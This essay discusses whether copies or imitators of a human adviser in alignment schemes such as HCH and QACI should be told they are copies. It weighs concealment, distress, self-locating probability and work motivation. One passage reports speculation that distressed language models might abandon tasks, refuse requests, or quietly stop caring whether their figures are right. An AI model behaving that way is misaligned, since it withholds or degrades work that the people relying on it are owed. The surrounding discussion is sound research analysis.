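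These figures are invented, and they assume that the copies react independently. Identical copies would tend to react alike, so in a real tree it is more likely that almost all or almost none of them would be distressed.

Instead of concealing anything, a designer can lower p by limiting each copy's report to a figure and a margin of error, which can't convey much of a mood. That format would work for the tunnel, but advice about what the city owes its poorer districts takes paragraphs. Concealment removes one cause of distress, but Hugh can still have a bad day for other reasons, and his distress would spread just as easily.

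Conversations between language models do fall into patterns like these. In *models have some pretty funny attractor states* (2026), two instances of the same model talked to each other for thirty turns. Pairs of GPT-5.2 kept drifting into designing systems and procedures. One pair that began with climbing ended by repeating a line about how gyms grade their routes. A list of rules against designing things didn't stop the drift, and by turn 22 the models had produced a branching decision system. Combining the rules with a set topic worked better, and that conversation stayed on climbing to the end. Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less than the other models.

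The experiments did not test distress or disclosure, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used. The results still give some reason to think the pull would be weaker in a tree, where every node has a set topic. In a tree with ten levels, a message also travels at most nine steps down and nine back up.

It is less clear what a distressed copy would do besides write sad text. *Gemma Needs Help*, a study of distress in language models quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), speculates that future models might abandon tasks or refuse requests to reduce their distress. A copy that finished the job but had stopped caring whether the figures were right would do more harm, because an abandoned task would be easy to spot.

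### Concealment isn't normal either

An obvious reply is that a copy that doesn't know it is a copy isn't in normal circumstances either, though nobody seems to have made this point in print. The copy is running on a computer and may be wrong about the date. To make the day seem ordinary, the designer has to provide a desk, weather outside the window, lunch and a reason why the phone is dead. The copy also has a question-answering machine, which Hugh doesn't have on an ordinary day.

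This is true, but Hugh's judgment depends on what he believes about his circumstances. If he thinks it is an ordinary Tuesday, he will probably weigh risks as he normally does, even if he is wrong. So the normal-judgment argument still holds as long as the copy keeps believing the story.

If the story fails, the copy may be worse off than if the designer had told it the truth. A copy that finds out for itself gets the same shock, with no explanation and a good reason to distrust whoever set the question. It is also more likely to conclude that the city isn't real. Suppose that 1% of copies behave erratically when someone tells them properly, and 10% do when they find out alone. Concealment then produces fewer erratic copies only if less than a tenth of them find out. The comparison depends on the real percentages, which are unknown, and on whether the secret would last.

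People also get used to unusual situations, as a surgeon gets used to operating. If Hugh's copies all come from the same scan, they can't get used to being copies, because each one is on its first day as a copy. A designer could address this by letting one copy live with the knowledge for a few weeks and then copying that one. Its judgment would differ slightly from the original Hugh's, but the designer could compare their answers to the same questions.

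The argument for concealment is strongest for imitators. An imitator that predicts what Hugh would do on an ordinary day doesn't need a simulated window or lunch, and if it has no experiences, it can't be distressed to learn that it is a copy. The designer only has to leave the note saying it is a copy out of the training examples and the questions. The imitator will still make mistakes based on false premises, such as promising to ring Marta, and these need fixing in some other way.

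It is easiest to conceal from an emulation that it is a copy when the question is short and self-contained. A copy that spends forty minutes proving a lemma has little reason to try the phone. But Hugh's ordinary judgment matters least for questions like that. A copy asked how much risk the city should accept might spend the whole day on it, think about its own life, and want to talk to people it knows.

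## Designs that try to avoid the choice

Some designs try to avoid the choice between telling a copy that it is a copy and concealing it by changing who reads what. They never give a copy a false account of itself or tell it that it is a copy. Their inventors mostly had other purposes, so the conclusions about disclosure come largely from how the designs work.

### One question in a hundred

Christiano's essay on considered judgment, which introduced the function J, describes how to build it using a predictor, a program that guesses the next entry in a log of past questions and answers. Suppose Hugh asks J what the tunnel will cost. J treats his question as the last line of the log and returns the predictor's guess at the next line. There is also a 1% chance that J calls in the living Hugh to answer a training question, then adds the question and his answer to the log. He has a few days to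 answer and can consult J, but each query he sends it has the same 1% chance of starting another live session.

If the predictor never errs, its guess is always what Hugh would have written with J's help, so J = R[J] and the recipe has produced his considered judgment. With ten queries per sitting, as in cousin_it's version, each live sitting leads on average to 0.1 more, so the full tree of 1,111,111,111 sittings is replaced by an average of about 1.11 live ones and eleven predictions.

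Christiano first considered drawing the training questions at random, but saw two problems. Nearly all random files are gibberish, so a predictor could be wrong about every meaningful question and still do very well on average. Hugh might also react oddly to the rare meaningful question. Someone who flips 100,000 coins and sees them spell out a sensible question about scientific method may rightly conclude that something suspicious is going on, and what he would do next is hard to predict and practically impossible to test. In the revised recipe, the predictor writes the training questions itself, imitating those that come up while answering others, so a training question about tunnels looks to Hugh like any other question about tunnels.

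The designer could leave a note on Hugh's desk saying either "you are a copy" or "you are the original", but neither note would be true both when the designer collects his answers and when the predictor reuses them. The first is false whenever a person reads it, because only the living Hugh sits at the desk, and the predictor will learn answers he gave while believing something false. The second is true for Hugh but false of whatever the predictor runs in his place. Leaving no note has the same effect as the second one, since Hugh knows who he is. No author seems to have pointed out this problem.

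A designer can avoid the problem by making a request, which is neither true nor false. Anybody can be asked to "write as you would if you could never ring anyone again". The living Hugh would have to pretend, though, and the word "if" would mislead an emulation by suggesting that it can ring people.

The designer also has to decide early whether to tell Hugh. In the 2018 version of the scheme, Christiano and colleagues save a transcript of each live session, with the question, the subquestions and their replies, and the final answer. They train a model on these transcripts to predict the person's moves. If the designer briefs Hugh before the session, the briefing influences every move but appears in no transcript, so the model learns its effects and can't separate them from the rest of his behavior. A designer who later changed their mind would have to collect new answers from Hugh, and even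 the toy problems took tens of thousands of examples. Putting the briefing in the text of some questions and leaving it out of others is more flexible, because the model can then learn how Hugh answers in each case.

Even a mathematical guarantee of good imitation depends on how the person was briefed. Cohen and Hutter (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action the person might take, and asks the person with whatever probability is left over. If its estimates for three possible actions were 50%, 30% and 15%, it would ask 5% of the time. The requests become rarer over time, and Cohen and Hutter prove a limit on how likely the imitator is to cause any event that would have been unlikely with the person in charge throughout. But if a designer's lie made Hugh reckless, a reckless answer would not be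 unlikely from Hugh himself, so the guarantee doesn't rule it out.

### A notice that is true for every reader

The designer could instead write one message for everybody. An open-status notice of this kind might read:

> Hugh and copies of Hugh receive this message in the same words. You may be any of them. You have one day to work on one question. You can't contact anyone outside, and you won't come back to this question. Tonight the original goes home and the copies stop.

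All of this has to be true of the living Hugh as well, so he must hand in his phone and give up any chance of correcting his answer later. A useful side effect is that the predictor now learns from a man who couldn't ring Marta and so wrote down that she would know about the ground. The first participants would need a different text, because they sit down before any copies exist.

The notice also removes the mismatch between root and copies that arises when only the copies get a note. If the root gets the same notice, R′ applies at every node and the tree has a single definition again. But the tree now defines what Hugh would conclude while unsure which Hugh he is, so a designer who wants his ordinary judgment won't get it this way.

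The closest precedent is a thought experiment in Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when he receives a letter that doesn't address him by name. The senders, who never issue false or misleading messages, say they have made a duplicate of Dr. Evil in a replica of the battlestation, and that the duplicate is reading the same letter. They will treat the duplicate well if he surrenders and torture him otherwise. Elga argues that Dr. Evil can't remain certain that he is the original. The letter therefore gives him a reason to surrender, even though it contains no lie.

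Hugh's notice contains no threat, but it would make him similarly unsure whether he is a copy. Unlike a note given only to copies, the open notice can also upset a living man who had breakfast with his family and now has a reason to doubt that he will see them tonight. He might get used to it, because after fifty sittings he would remember going home on fifty evenings, and that would probably calm him. But a copy made from a scan on the fifty-first morning, which would not be going home, would have the same memories and be just as calm.

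The notice also sacrifices clarity. A copy that knew the date of its scan could allow for changes in the price of steel since then, but a reader of the notice knows only that its information may be out of date. It can still write "100 million at the prices I remember from 14 March" and leave the adjustment to someone who knows the date, which is good practice at any node. But this works only where the reader can see that the date matters. On a broad question about the city's future, the date may affect the whole answer without the reader noticing.

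"You may be any of them" also leaves out the proportions. It would be true whether half the readers were living people or only one in a billion were. In Cohen and Hutter's scheme, the share of living people keeps falling while the wording stays the same. The designer could add the numbers, though how confident each reader should then be of its own status is a separate question. Even with the numbers, a designer who uses emulations knows which readers are copies and doesn't tell them. This is still concealment, although it leaves the copy in doubt instead of giving it a false belief.

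With imitators, the notice may not create any doubt. Suppose Hugh believes that imitators have no experiences. He concludes from his experience of reading the notice that he must be the living Hugh, and relaxes. The predictor then learns from a man who has dismissed the notice. If he is wrong about imitators, a sufficiently faithful one will reason the same way and falsely conclude that it is going home. Adding a line to the notice could prevent this: "We don't know whether copies have experiences, so don't take yours as proof that you are the original."

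### Whether an imitator is someone

Many designers would say they needn't worry about deceiving an imitator, because deception requires somebody who ends up with a false belief. An imitator uses the words "you are at your own desk" to narrow down what Hugh would write, much as a weather model uses a pressure reading. Feeding a weather model a false reading gives a bad forecast, but it wrongs nobody. On this view, designers owe the truth only to living participants, and can easily tell them that they are the originals, that a model will learn from their answers, and that they should write for readers who can't come back to them with questions.

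The counterargument is that predicting a person well enough may create one. An encyclopedia entry by Yudkowsky and others uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "mindcrime" for moral harm inside an AI's thinking, for example if the AI contains conscious beings who suffer. This could happen by accident if the best model for predicting humans is detailed enough to be a person. The model needn't be the same person as its subject, or have indistinguishable experiences. The entry adds in passing that it would be a model of somebody who doesn't believe they are a model. In an amplification tree, a predictor that modelled Hugh at his desk in enough detail would have made a copy that wrongly believed it was Hugh at his desk, even though nobody had decided to conceal anything.

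An efficient predictor might avoid this by never running one particular Hugh. It could track how likely he is to write various things, as a forecaster can give the chance of rain without simulating every drop. In *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky regards as hand-waving the claim that such abstractions would keep a model from being conscious, even one that accurately predicted what you would say about your own consciousness. His larger worry is an AI that creates millions or trillions of hypotheses about people, "models that are actually people, who die when they are disproven".

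Yudkowsky proposed as a safeguard a test with two possible results, "definitely not a person" and "don't know". The test may answer "don't know" about any number of harmless programs, but it must never clear a program that is a person. It must also clear something complex enough to model people acceptably, since a test that always answered "don't know" would be useless. A designer with such a test could run only predictors that passed it and put anything in the prompt. Finding one is likely to be very hard, and using the tree to search for one would be a bad idea, because asking an AI to predict what people would conclude after a thousand years of thinking about consciousness is unusually likely to make it model conscious people.

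The designer can't settle the question by asking an expert either. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that nobody, including the experts, knows whether AI systems are conscious. He rejects the view that near-term AI consciousness is obviously impossible. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene is the leading advocate of what is probably the leading scientific theory of consciousness, and in 2017 he and two collaborators argued that a few straightforward changes could make self-driving cars conscious. These arguments make it hard to be sure that an imitator of Hugh wouldn't be conscious, though they don't show that it would be.

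A program that strings together Hugh's favourite phrases is not a person, but it is also useless as an adviser. The reply that an imitator is not a person becomes less convincing as the imitation improves, and HCH assumes perfect imitation. Yudkowsky made a related concession to Christiano in their exchange about genies. He accepted that replacing most of a user's answers with accurate predictions would add no new catastrophe to those the original genie might cause, as long as nothing else went wrong and mindcrime didn't count as a catastrophe. He also thought that examining the user's brain at the molecular level "plus some amount of mindcrime" might make it possible to predict the user in every case.

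A designer can reduce the risk by predicting less of Hugh, as Christiano and colleagues do when they train a model only on the person's moves. Predicting that Hugh would ask about usefulness, cost and risk probably requires modeling much less of him than reproducing a day of his thoughts. This approach works less well on questions where the thinking can't be reduced to a few moves, such as how much risk the city should accept.

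### A week with one file changed

The question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, uses no notes. Leake describes it in *an evangelion dialogue explaining the qaci alignment plan*. Before anyone launches the AI, a computer generates a large file of random data and a person opens it. The file contains no question, but the AI's goal depends on what the person would have written, over about a week, if it had contained one. The week is over before the AI starts, so the AI can't manipulate the person into giving a convenient answer.

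To answer the question, the person has to find a way to score the AI's possible actions, which is a lot to work out in a week. They can therefore answer by requesting another run of the same week with their notes in the file, or many runs at once, so that the work continues if the person in one of them is hit by a truck. The result closely resembles an amplification tree in which every node is the same person in the same week.

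Leake and Persson state the plan mathematically in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, which makes clear how little the person would notice. They search for pairs of programs. The first splits the state of the world into the file and everything else, and the second puts the world back together with a different file of the same length. Each pair has to work for every possible file. Leake and Persson then search the future of the altered world for the answer, which carries a signature computed from the question and the answer together.

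"Everything else" includes the room, the weather, the person's memories and a working phone, so if Hugh were the user, he could ring Marta. The only difference would be a readable question in place of random data. The chance that a random file starts with any given forty-character sentence is about 1 in 10⁹⁶, so a user who understands the plan and finds a question can be practically certain that this isn't the week that really happened. In an earlier narrative account of the plan, which Leake and Persson describe as not entirely up to date, the plan succeeds only if the user understands it. The design therefore amounts to disclosure, even though nobody writes the sentence "you are a copy". Christiano changed his recipe so that nobody would find a meaningful question among random data, whereas QACI works only if the user finds one and recognises what it means.

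In the dialogue, one character asks what happens if the user "goes crazy from realizing that they're fictional". Another replies that the characters are fictional themselves, and argues that fictional people should help the outside world with whatever it seems to be attempting. She thinks that some people, including her, understand this well enough to act correctly. A third character then erases everyone's memory of the exchange. The only evidence here is a character's confidence in how she would behave. The practical suggestion is to choose a user who can cope with learning that they are fictional. This has the same drawback as Hanson's hand-picked ems, because such a person may have unusual views on other things too.

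Only the person with the file learns that he is a copy. If Hugh calls Marta during that week, she won't have seen the file. If the AI models her side of the call in enough detail to create a person, that person will be a copy who thinks she is the original. The same applies to his family and whoever sells him lunch. This problem arises because the design keeps the rest of the world the same. An ordinary tree doesn't have it, because each copy is alone in a room.

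What happens to these people depends largely on the AI. Leake's original proposal let the AI choose whether to simulate the user in fairly high detail or make rough guesses, and expected an aligned AI to deal with any harm to people inside the simulations. When a reader suggested saving the simulated users to disk so they could live in a later utopia, Leake agreed, and added that the AI could also recompute them, since the process is deterministic. Leake was willing to accept the "local deaths" of simulated Leakes for a better chance of saving the world. But the AI learns what to care about by working out what the user would write, so it may simulate many people before it learns that it should look after them.

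### Where the choice remains

If imitators have no experiences, briefing the living participants truthfully removes the dilemma, because only they can have beliefs about who they are, and those beliefs are true. The designer can then choose the rest of the wording by its effect on the answers. But if a good enough imitator does have experiences, the same design hides the truth from every such imitator, and the designer won't know when this began. The open-status notice, with the extra line about experiences, is a reasonable precaution against this for a designer who can accept its effect on the living participants.

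Emulations leave much less room to avoid the choice. The notice keeps a copy in doubt about whether he is a copy, though the designer knows. QACI lets its user find out, and a designer worried about erratic copies has the same reason to avoid that as to avoid leaving a note on the desk. Neither design would satisfy someone who wants Hugh's judgment on an ordinary day, because a day when he wonders whether he will go home tonight isn't ordinary.

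## Whether a copy would work it out

Concealment works only while the copy believes it is Hugh at his own desk, and Christiano's story about the coins shows how that belief could fail. He wrote that someone whose 100,000 coin flips spell out a sensible question may "(correctly) infer that something fishy is going on". Even someone who had put the odds against a hoax at a trillion to one should then think a hoax far more likely than luck.

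But "something fishy" could be a practical joke or a faulty counting machine, and the coins aren't evidence for one over the other. The person will conclude that he is a copy only if he has already heard of copies like this and finds that explanation more believable than a joke. So whether a copy works it out depends on what Hugh knew about trees of copies before his scan, as well as on how odd the copy's day looks.

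Christiano's revised recipe removed the coins, but a copy has other clues that it is a copy. No author seems to have listed them, and some would be much harder to remove.

### The clues

A copy of Hugh may be able to work out that it is a copy from memory alone. If he agreed to the project, every copy remembers agreeing to it, and the last thing it remembers may be lying down in the scanner. The designer could choose somebody who has never heard of the project and scan him on a pretext, but his copies would know nothing about how to use the tree.

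The designer could also tamper with the copy. *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) suggests that a far more advanced civilisation could stop the people in its simulations from noticing anything wrong by editing the brain of anyone who had spotted an anomaly, or by going back a few seconds and rerunning the scene differently. Both methods would do some damage in a tree. An edited Hugh is no longer quite the man whose judgment the designer wanted. Rerunning leaves him intact, but if the designer discards every sitting in which he notices something wrong with the room, the remaining answers come from sittings in which he was less observant, and probably also less likely to notice something wrong with the question.

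The original has a machine on his desk too, so a copy can't infer much from having one, but the machine may respond more slowly for the original. Time is supposed to stop for each person while the copies below him work. A designer can pause an emulation so that its answers seem to arrive at once, but can't pause the living Hugh. If a sitting lasts 24 hours and the emulations run a thousand times faster than he does, he has to wait at least thirteen minutes for each answer while the nine levels below him work. To hide the difference, the designer would have to make the copies wait as well, which adds more than two hours to a day with ten queries. This clue disappears if the machine is a trained model, which replies quickly to everybody.

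At the bottom of the tree the machine doesn't work at all, so nine in ten nodes would need a story about a fault.

The machine's answers would also read like Hugh's own work, though he might not notice. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) asked 237 people to solve five logic problems and explain their answers. The researchers then showed them the problems again, with answers and explanations that they attributed to other people, though one set was the participant's own. When the researchers revealed the trick, 53% said they had noticed it, but only about a third of those could say which problem it was. In a second experiment, with 174 people, 46% said they had noticed, and 40% of those picked the right problem. In both experiments, fewer than one person in five said they had noticed and could also identify the right problem.

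These people had written the text only minutes earlier and could remember it. A copy has never seen the answers it gets, so it would have to recognise the style or the thinking. But it may read ten answers in a day, and some will contain things that few other people know. If the machine's answer is that Marta would know about the ground, Hugh will wonder how her name got into it. The designer could have a model rewrite every answer in neutral prose and remove Marta's name, but her name may be the most useful part of the answer.

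A dead phone could be another clue. Simulating a room takes little computation. Bostrom puts the capacity of the human senses at about 100 million bits per second, so supplying them takes almost no computation compared with running the brain. Bostrom (2025) adds in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that simulators need to fill in only as much detail as the people inside would notice. Other people are much harder to simulate. If Hugh rings Marta, the designer has to produce a convincing Marta, and she still won't know whether the real ground is wet. It is easier to tell Hugh that the line is broken, and he only has to believe it for a day.

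People can miss strange things. Bostrom notes that we usually fail to realise we are dreaming, although dreams are full of anomalies. But dreamers are less critical than usual, and a tree needs Hugh to be fully alert.

A copy may be able to work out what he is from the question he receives. If Hugh meant to compare two transport designs and is instead asked about the price of steel, he can tell that he isn't at the root. The card described above has a similar problem, because anyone who understands the tree could work out from its line about earlier splits that he is a copy, unless living participants also get questions like the one about steel.

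### Adding the clues up

None of this has to amount to proof. Suppose Hugh knows about the project and thinks there is a 1% chance that he is a copy. He then finds that he can't reach anyone outside, the machine replies instantly, and its answers sound like him. Say that a copy would almost always have a day like this, and that the original would have one about once in a thousand days. Under Bayes' theorem, Hugh should multiply his original odds by the ratio between those two likelihoods:

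(1 : 99) × 1,000 = 1,000 : 99.

He should now be about 91% confident that he is a copy.

The result depends heavily on how likely he initially thought it was that he was a copy. If he had put the chance at one in a million, the same evidence would raise it only to 0.1%, and he would sensibly blame the phone company. The evidence would raise an initial estimate of 50% to 99.9%.

The evidence is also easy to overstate. Three clues, each ten times as likely for a copy as for the original, would together give the factor of 1,000 if they were independent. But a single network fault could cause all three by cutting off the phone and the internet and making the machine fall back on stored replies. The factor may then be only ten, which would put Hugh's probability of being a copy at about 9%. The designer can lower the factor further by giving the original equally strange days, for example by taking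 away his phone, as happens under the open-status notice.

### One Hugh among a billion

The 1% was arbitrary. To choose a better figure, Hugh needs more than facts about the project, because he could know exactly when the tree started and how many copies it contains and still not know which of them he was. A belief about which copy he is would be a self-locating belief, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) defines as a belief about one's position in the world, as opposed to a belief about how the world is in itself.

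In Elga's thought experiment, Dr. Evil receives a letter saying that he has a duplicate. Elga proposes that if several people in the same world are in states they can't tell apart from the inside, each should be equally confident of being any one of them. Under this rule, Dr. Evil should think it 50% likely that he is the duplicate.

The rule compares only people who exist in the same possible world. Elga calls it absurd to extend the rule so that everyone must take seriously the idea of being a lone brain in a vat in an otherwise empty universe. So if Hugh thinks there is a 1% chance that the tree is already running, the rule doesn't require him to raise that figure, though some philosophers would raise it because a world with the tree contains so many more Hughs. The rule does require him to assign almost all of that 1% to being a copy.

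Elga argues for the rule with a sleeper called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers duplicate him and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. The coin has no effect on the duplication. Whoever wakes up doesn't know how the coin landed or whether he is Al. Elga makes two claims about him:

- If he learned that he was Al, he should still give heads a 10% chance. So "heads, and I'm Al" is a ninth as likely as "tails, and I'm Al".
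- If he learned that either the coin landed heads and he was Al, or it landed tails and he was the duplicate, he should again give heads a 10% chance. So "heads, and I'm Al" is also a ninth as likely as "tails, and I'm the duplicate".

The two tails cases must then be equally likely. The coin doesn't affect who he is, so he is equally likely to be Al or the duplicate whichever way it landed.

To support the second claim, Elga changes the story so that only one of the two wakes up, Al if the coin lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails, while the other stays in a coma. Elga thinks that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin. The duplicate has the same memories as Al. If each trusted his memory of being Al, whoever woke up would be confident that the coin landed heads, even though it lands tails nine times in ten.

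This argument persuades only someone who already finds the second claim plausible. Suppose that, in the version where both wake, Al would be 90% sure of being Al. "Heads, and I'm Al" and "tails, and I'm the duplicate" would then each have a probability of 9%, so when he wakes in the coma version he should put heads at 50%. He should stay at 10% for heads only if he started out thinking he was equally likely to be Al or the duplicate, which is what Elga set out to prove.

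Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that Elga confuses risk with uncertainty. A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land but has good reason to give each slot a probability of 1 in 37. Nobody has comparable grounds for assigning a probability to a nuclear attack on an American city this century, and Weatherson thinks Al has none for assigning a probability to being Al.

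Weatherson compares Al to Jane, whose neighbour Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to bet on. Jane knows nothing about the horses, but she gives the die a one-in-six chance of having landed on two. Then she hears Mack celebrating a win. Since Mack won, the die landed on two only if the second horse won, so she is now as unsure about the die as she is about the race. Al becomes unsure about his coin in the same way once the result depends on who he is. Weatherson would have Al give both possibilities the same range of probabilities, say from 20% to 80%.

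The debate is still open. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that there is never a rationally compelling way to assign purely self-locating credences, while Builes, in *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, defends a restricted indifference principle. Weatherson's objection doesn't help a designer much, because a Hugh who can't put a number on being the original is still unsure whether he is. Adlam's view might help more. If nothing compels Hugh to divide his confidence evenly, he could perhaps stay sure that he was the original without reasoning badly. Whether he would stay sure depends on his psychology.

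Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, examine a different response, giving less weight to being a massively deceived person than to being an undeceived one in the same world. With a discount factor of 0.1, each deceived person counts for a tenth as much. They think this bias has attractions. If humanity began to develop a way of keeping deluded people in vats, someone who instead accepted indifference but was sure of not being deluded would have to predict that the technology would fail, which is an odd thing to conclude without empirical evidence.

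But the bias can conflict with the odds of a fair coin. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a person born tomorrow will be deceived. The bias gives less total weight to a world with a deceived person. Given some plausible assumptions, it follows that the fair coin is less likely to land on the side that produces the deception, even before anyone has any evidence.

If Hugh knows that cousin_it's tree is running but hasn't yet read his question, his chance of being the original under Elga's rule is 1 in 1,111,111,111. A discount factor of 0.1 raises this to about 1 in 111 million, and even odds would require a factor of about one billionth. The discount applies only to copies who are deceived, so if the designer tells the copies the truth, Hugh has no reason to count them for less.

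Elga was uneasy about cases like this. Dr. Evil could protect himself by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as him and each facing torture if it surrendered. He would then probably be one of those brains, and should refuse to surrender. His enemies could respond with thousands of brains of their own, and he with millions. A designer who wanted Hugh to be reasonably confident of being the original would likewise have to outnumber the copies with living sittings, and a billion of those would take Hugh about three million years.

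Strictly, Elga's rule stops applying once Hugh reads his question, because the copies no longer have matching experiences. Bostrom argues that an even split doesn't require matching experiences. If 30% of people carry a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects, you should be 30% confident that you carry it, however different your life is from other people's. He says the same about being in a simulation, as long as you have no information about whether you are in one.

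A narrow question makes it even less likely that Hugh is the original. A question as broad as the one about the city's transport makes it more likely, but his chance is still small. If only one copy in ten million receives a question that broad, 111 copies do, and his chance of being the original is under 1%.

This reasoning requires Hugh to know that the tree is running. If he has never heard of it, he can dismiss the idea that he is a copy like any other far-fetched worry. But it is hard for a designer to keep him ignorant, because a copy who understands how to use the tree also understands most of what he needs to work out that he is in it.

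### A billion chances to notice

Even if the designer hides the truth so well that only one copy in a million finds out, about 1,100 copies in cousin_it's tree will know, and each can mention it in its answer. If every reader passes the news up, roughly 6,000 other nodes will hear of it, including the root. Those nodes are a tiny part of the tree, but they include all ten copies who report directly to Hugh, the hundred below them, and about two-thirds of the thousand below those. These copies have the broadest questions, where the case for Hugh's ordinary judgment was strongest.

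The designer could screen the answers before anyone reads them, but removing every remark about copies, dates or dead phones would also remove warnings that readers need, such as a note that a price may be out of date.

These figures treat the billion copies as independent of one another, but discoveries, like distress, would tend to occur together. If every copy reacted identically, there would be a one-in-a-million chance that the whole tree found out, and otherwise nobody would. The average number of discoveries would be about 1,100 in either case, but it is practically certain that somebody finds out only if the copies are independent.

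A real tree would fall somewhere in between, because the copies share the room and Hugh's memories but have different questions. If the dead phone is enough to make Hugh suspicious, it will probably do so at almost every node. The same goes for Elga's argument, if Hugh is the kind of person who would think of it on a slow afternoon. Other clues will appear only in particular questions. If one question in a thousand depends on something that changed after the scan, most of the 1.1 million copies with those questions might work out what they are, while copies with other questions suspect nothing.

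A few trial sittings should show a designer most problems with the room, since nearly all copies will notice whatever one copy notices there. Questions that give the secret away are harder to catch if they are rare. If one question in a thousand does so, 300 trials with randomly chosen questions have about a 74% chance of including no such question.

An imitator finds out that it is a copy only in the sense that it predicts Hugh would write that he is one. If the real Hugh becomes suspicious during a training session and wrongly writes that he must be a copy, the model may learn to write the same thing at nodes where it is true.

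### Suspecting without knowing

A copy that starts to suspect it is a copy may never be sure. Its situation then differs both from that of a copy the designer has told and from that of one that believes it is living an ordinary day. In the Bayesian example, Hugh was 91% confident that he was a copy and had nobody to ask.

Concealment doesn't always lead to lasting suspicion. Suppose Hugh sees evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if he is a copy than if he isn't. He will end up between 10% and 95% confident that he is a copy if his initial estimate was between about 1 in 9,000 and 1 in 50. If he started lower, he will probably dismiss the clues, and if he started higher, he will be nearly certain. A Hugh who has never heard of the project is likely to stay ignorant, and one who knows the tree is running is likely to work it out. Lasting suspicion is most likely in someone who agreed to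 the project but thinks it hasn't begun. The typical volunteer may well be in this position, since the copies' start date is the easiest thing to hide from someone who has agreed to a scan.

Suspicion is less clearly the worst of the three. A suspicious copy may spend much of the day testing the phone and may distrust whoever set the question. But if it thinks there is a 91% chance that it is a copy, it could simply write its answer as a copy should, for readers who can't come back to it with questions. Doing so would do little harm if it turned out to be the original.

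There is no evidence from copies, but people at risk of an inherited disease also move from suspicion to knowledge. *Do Attachment Style and Emotion Regulation Strategies Indicate Distress in Predictive Testing?* measured distress in people who took genetic tests for Huntington's disease or one of two other inherited brain diseases. The 33 people who carried a disease gene had a median distress score of 0.32 before the test, then 0.24 and 0.35 at the next two measurements. The 65 non-carriers went from 0.28 to 0.21 and then 0.19. The researchers describe the median scores for the whole group as low throughout. Carriers were not clearly more or less distressed after learning their result than when they only suspected it.

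*Genetic testing for monogenic forms of motor neuron disease/amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* is less reassuring. Deciding whether to take the test, waiting for the result and receiving it can all be particularly hard. Distress after bad news may be temporary, as an American study from 2011 found, but more recent research suggests that bad news without support afterwards can contribute to suicide attempts.

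These people had asked for their results and had time to get used to them, whereas a copy has only a day. The designer can at least choose when to break the news and explain it properly, which matters if support makes as much difference to copies as it seems to make to patients.

The designer could estimate the danger before the scan by asking Hugh how likely he thinks it is that the tree is already running. If he says one in a million, his copies may well not realize what they are, despite the clues. If he says 1%, they will probably work out most of the truth, and the designer would do better to tell them. But asking the question would probably raise his estimate.

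## How knowing changes the quality of the work

Knowing what it is could make a copy's answers better or worse, whether the designer tells it or it works this out alone. Nobody has made a human copy, so the evidence comes from living people and language models. Researchers have given people different accounts of the same task and compared their work, and a few have had people answer questions in small pieces, much as copies would in a tree. These experiments give some evidence about two of the five facts a copy could learn: what its answer is for and where it sits in the tree. Almost none of them address the effect of learning that one is a copy.

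### Learning what the work is for

Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, hired 2,471 people in the United States and India through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small jobs, to mark cells in medical images. Each image had 90 cells. The workers didn't know that they were in an experiment. The researchers told one group that they were helping researchers find tumour cells, and thanked them for it. A second group got only basic instructions about marking "objects of interest". A third got the same instructions and a warning that nobody would keep their work. All three groups earned ten cents for the first image and a cent less for each further one, down to two cents.

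Knowing the purpose led people to do more work. In the tumour group, 46% labelled five or more images, compared with 37% of those given no explanation and 34% of those who expected their work to be thrown away. Knowing the purpose made no clear difference to accuracy, but expecting the work to be thrown away reduced it. Chandler and Kapelner counted a cell as found if the worker clicked within two pixels of its centre. By this measure, people who expected their work to be thrown away found a share of cells about 7 percentage points lower than people given no explanation. The true effect may be larger, because more of those who expected their work to be thrown away left without labelling anything, and the researchers presume they would have done worse.

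This is similar to telling a copy why its question is being asked. A copy that estimates the cost of a tunnel without knowing about the city's choice might be just as careful as one that knows, but it might stop working earlier in the day.

The third group's work disappeared, but a copy's work goes up the tree and it is the copy that disappears. So the experiment is not evidence that a copy would become careless on learning that it ends tonight. The experiment is more relevant to a designer who gives the same question to eleven copies and keeps the middle answer, because a copy that knew this would realise that its own answer had only a one in eleven chance of being kept.

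People also invent a purpose when nobody gives them one. A worker in the second group told the researchers, "I assumed the 'objects' were cells." Hugh would probably guess too, and if he wrongly thought the tunnel figure was for a newspaper article, he might round it to the nearest 100 million.

Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008), in *Man's search for meaning*, paid 104 students at MIT to find pairs of adjacent letters on sheets of random text. The first sheet earned 55 cents and each further one 5 cents less, until the student chose to stop. One group wrote their names on their sheets, and the experimenter looked each sheet over and filed it. For a second group, the experimenter put the sheets on a pile without looking at them, and for a third, fed them straight into a shredder. The first group completed an average of 9.0 sheets, the second 6.8 and the third 6.3. Ignoring the work therefore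 discouraged people nearly as much as destroying it, and the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant.

In a second experiment, 40 Harvard students built Lego figures for a falling wage. Half saw their finished figures pile up on the desk, and they stopped after 10.6 figures on average. For the other half, the experimenter took each figure apart while the student built the next, and these students stopped after 7.2.

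Both experiments measured how much people did rather than how well they did it. They still suggest a problem for the tree, because a copy at the bottom never sees anyone read its answer. The designer can't thank it afterwards, but can tell it beforehand who will read the answer and why. Ariely and colleagues question whether jobs should be broken into components, since workers then find it harder to see what their effort achieves. An amplification tree divides work into smaller pieces than most workplaces do.

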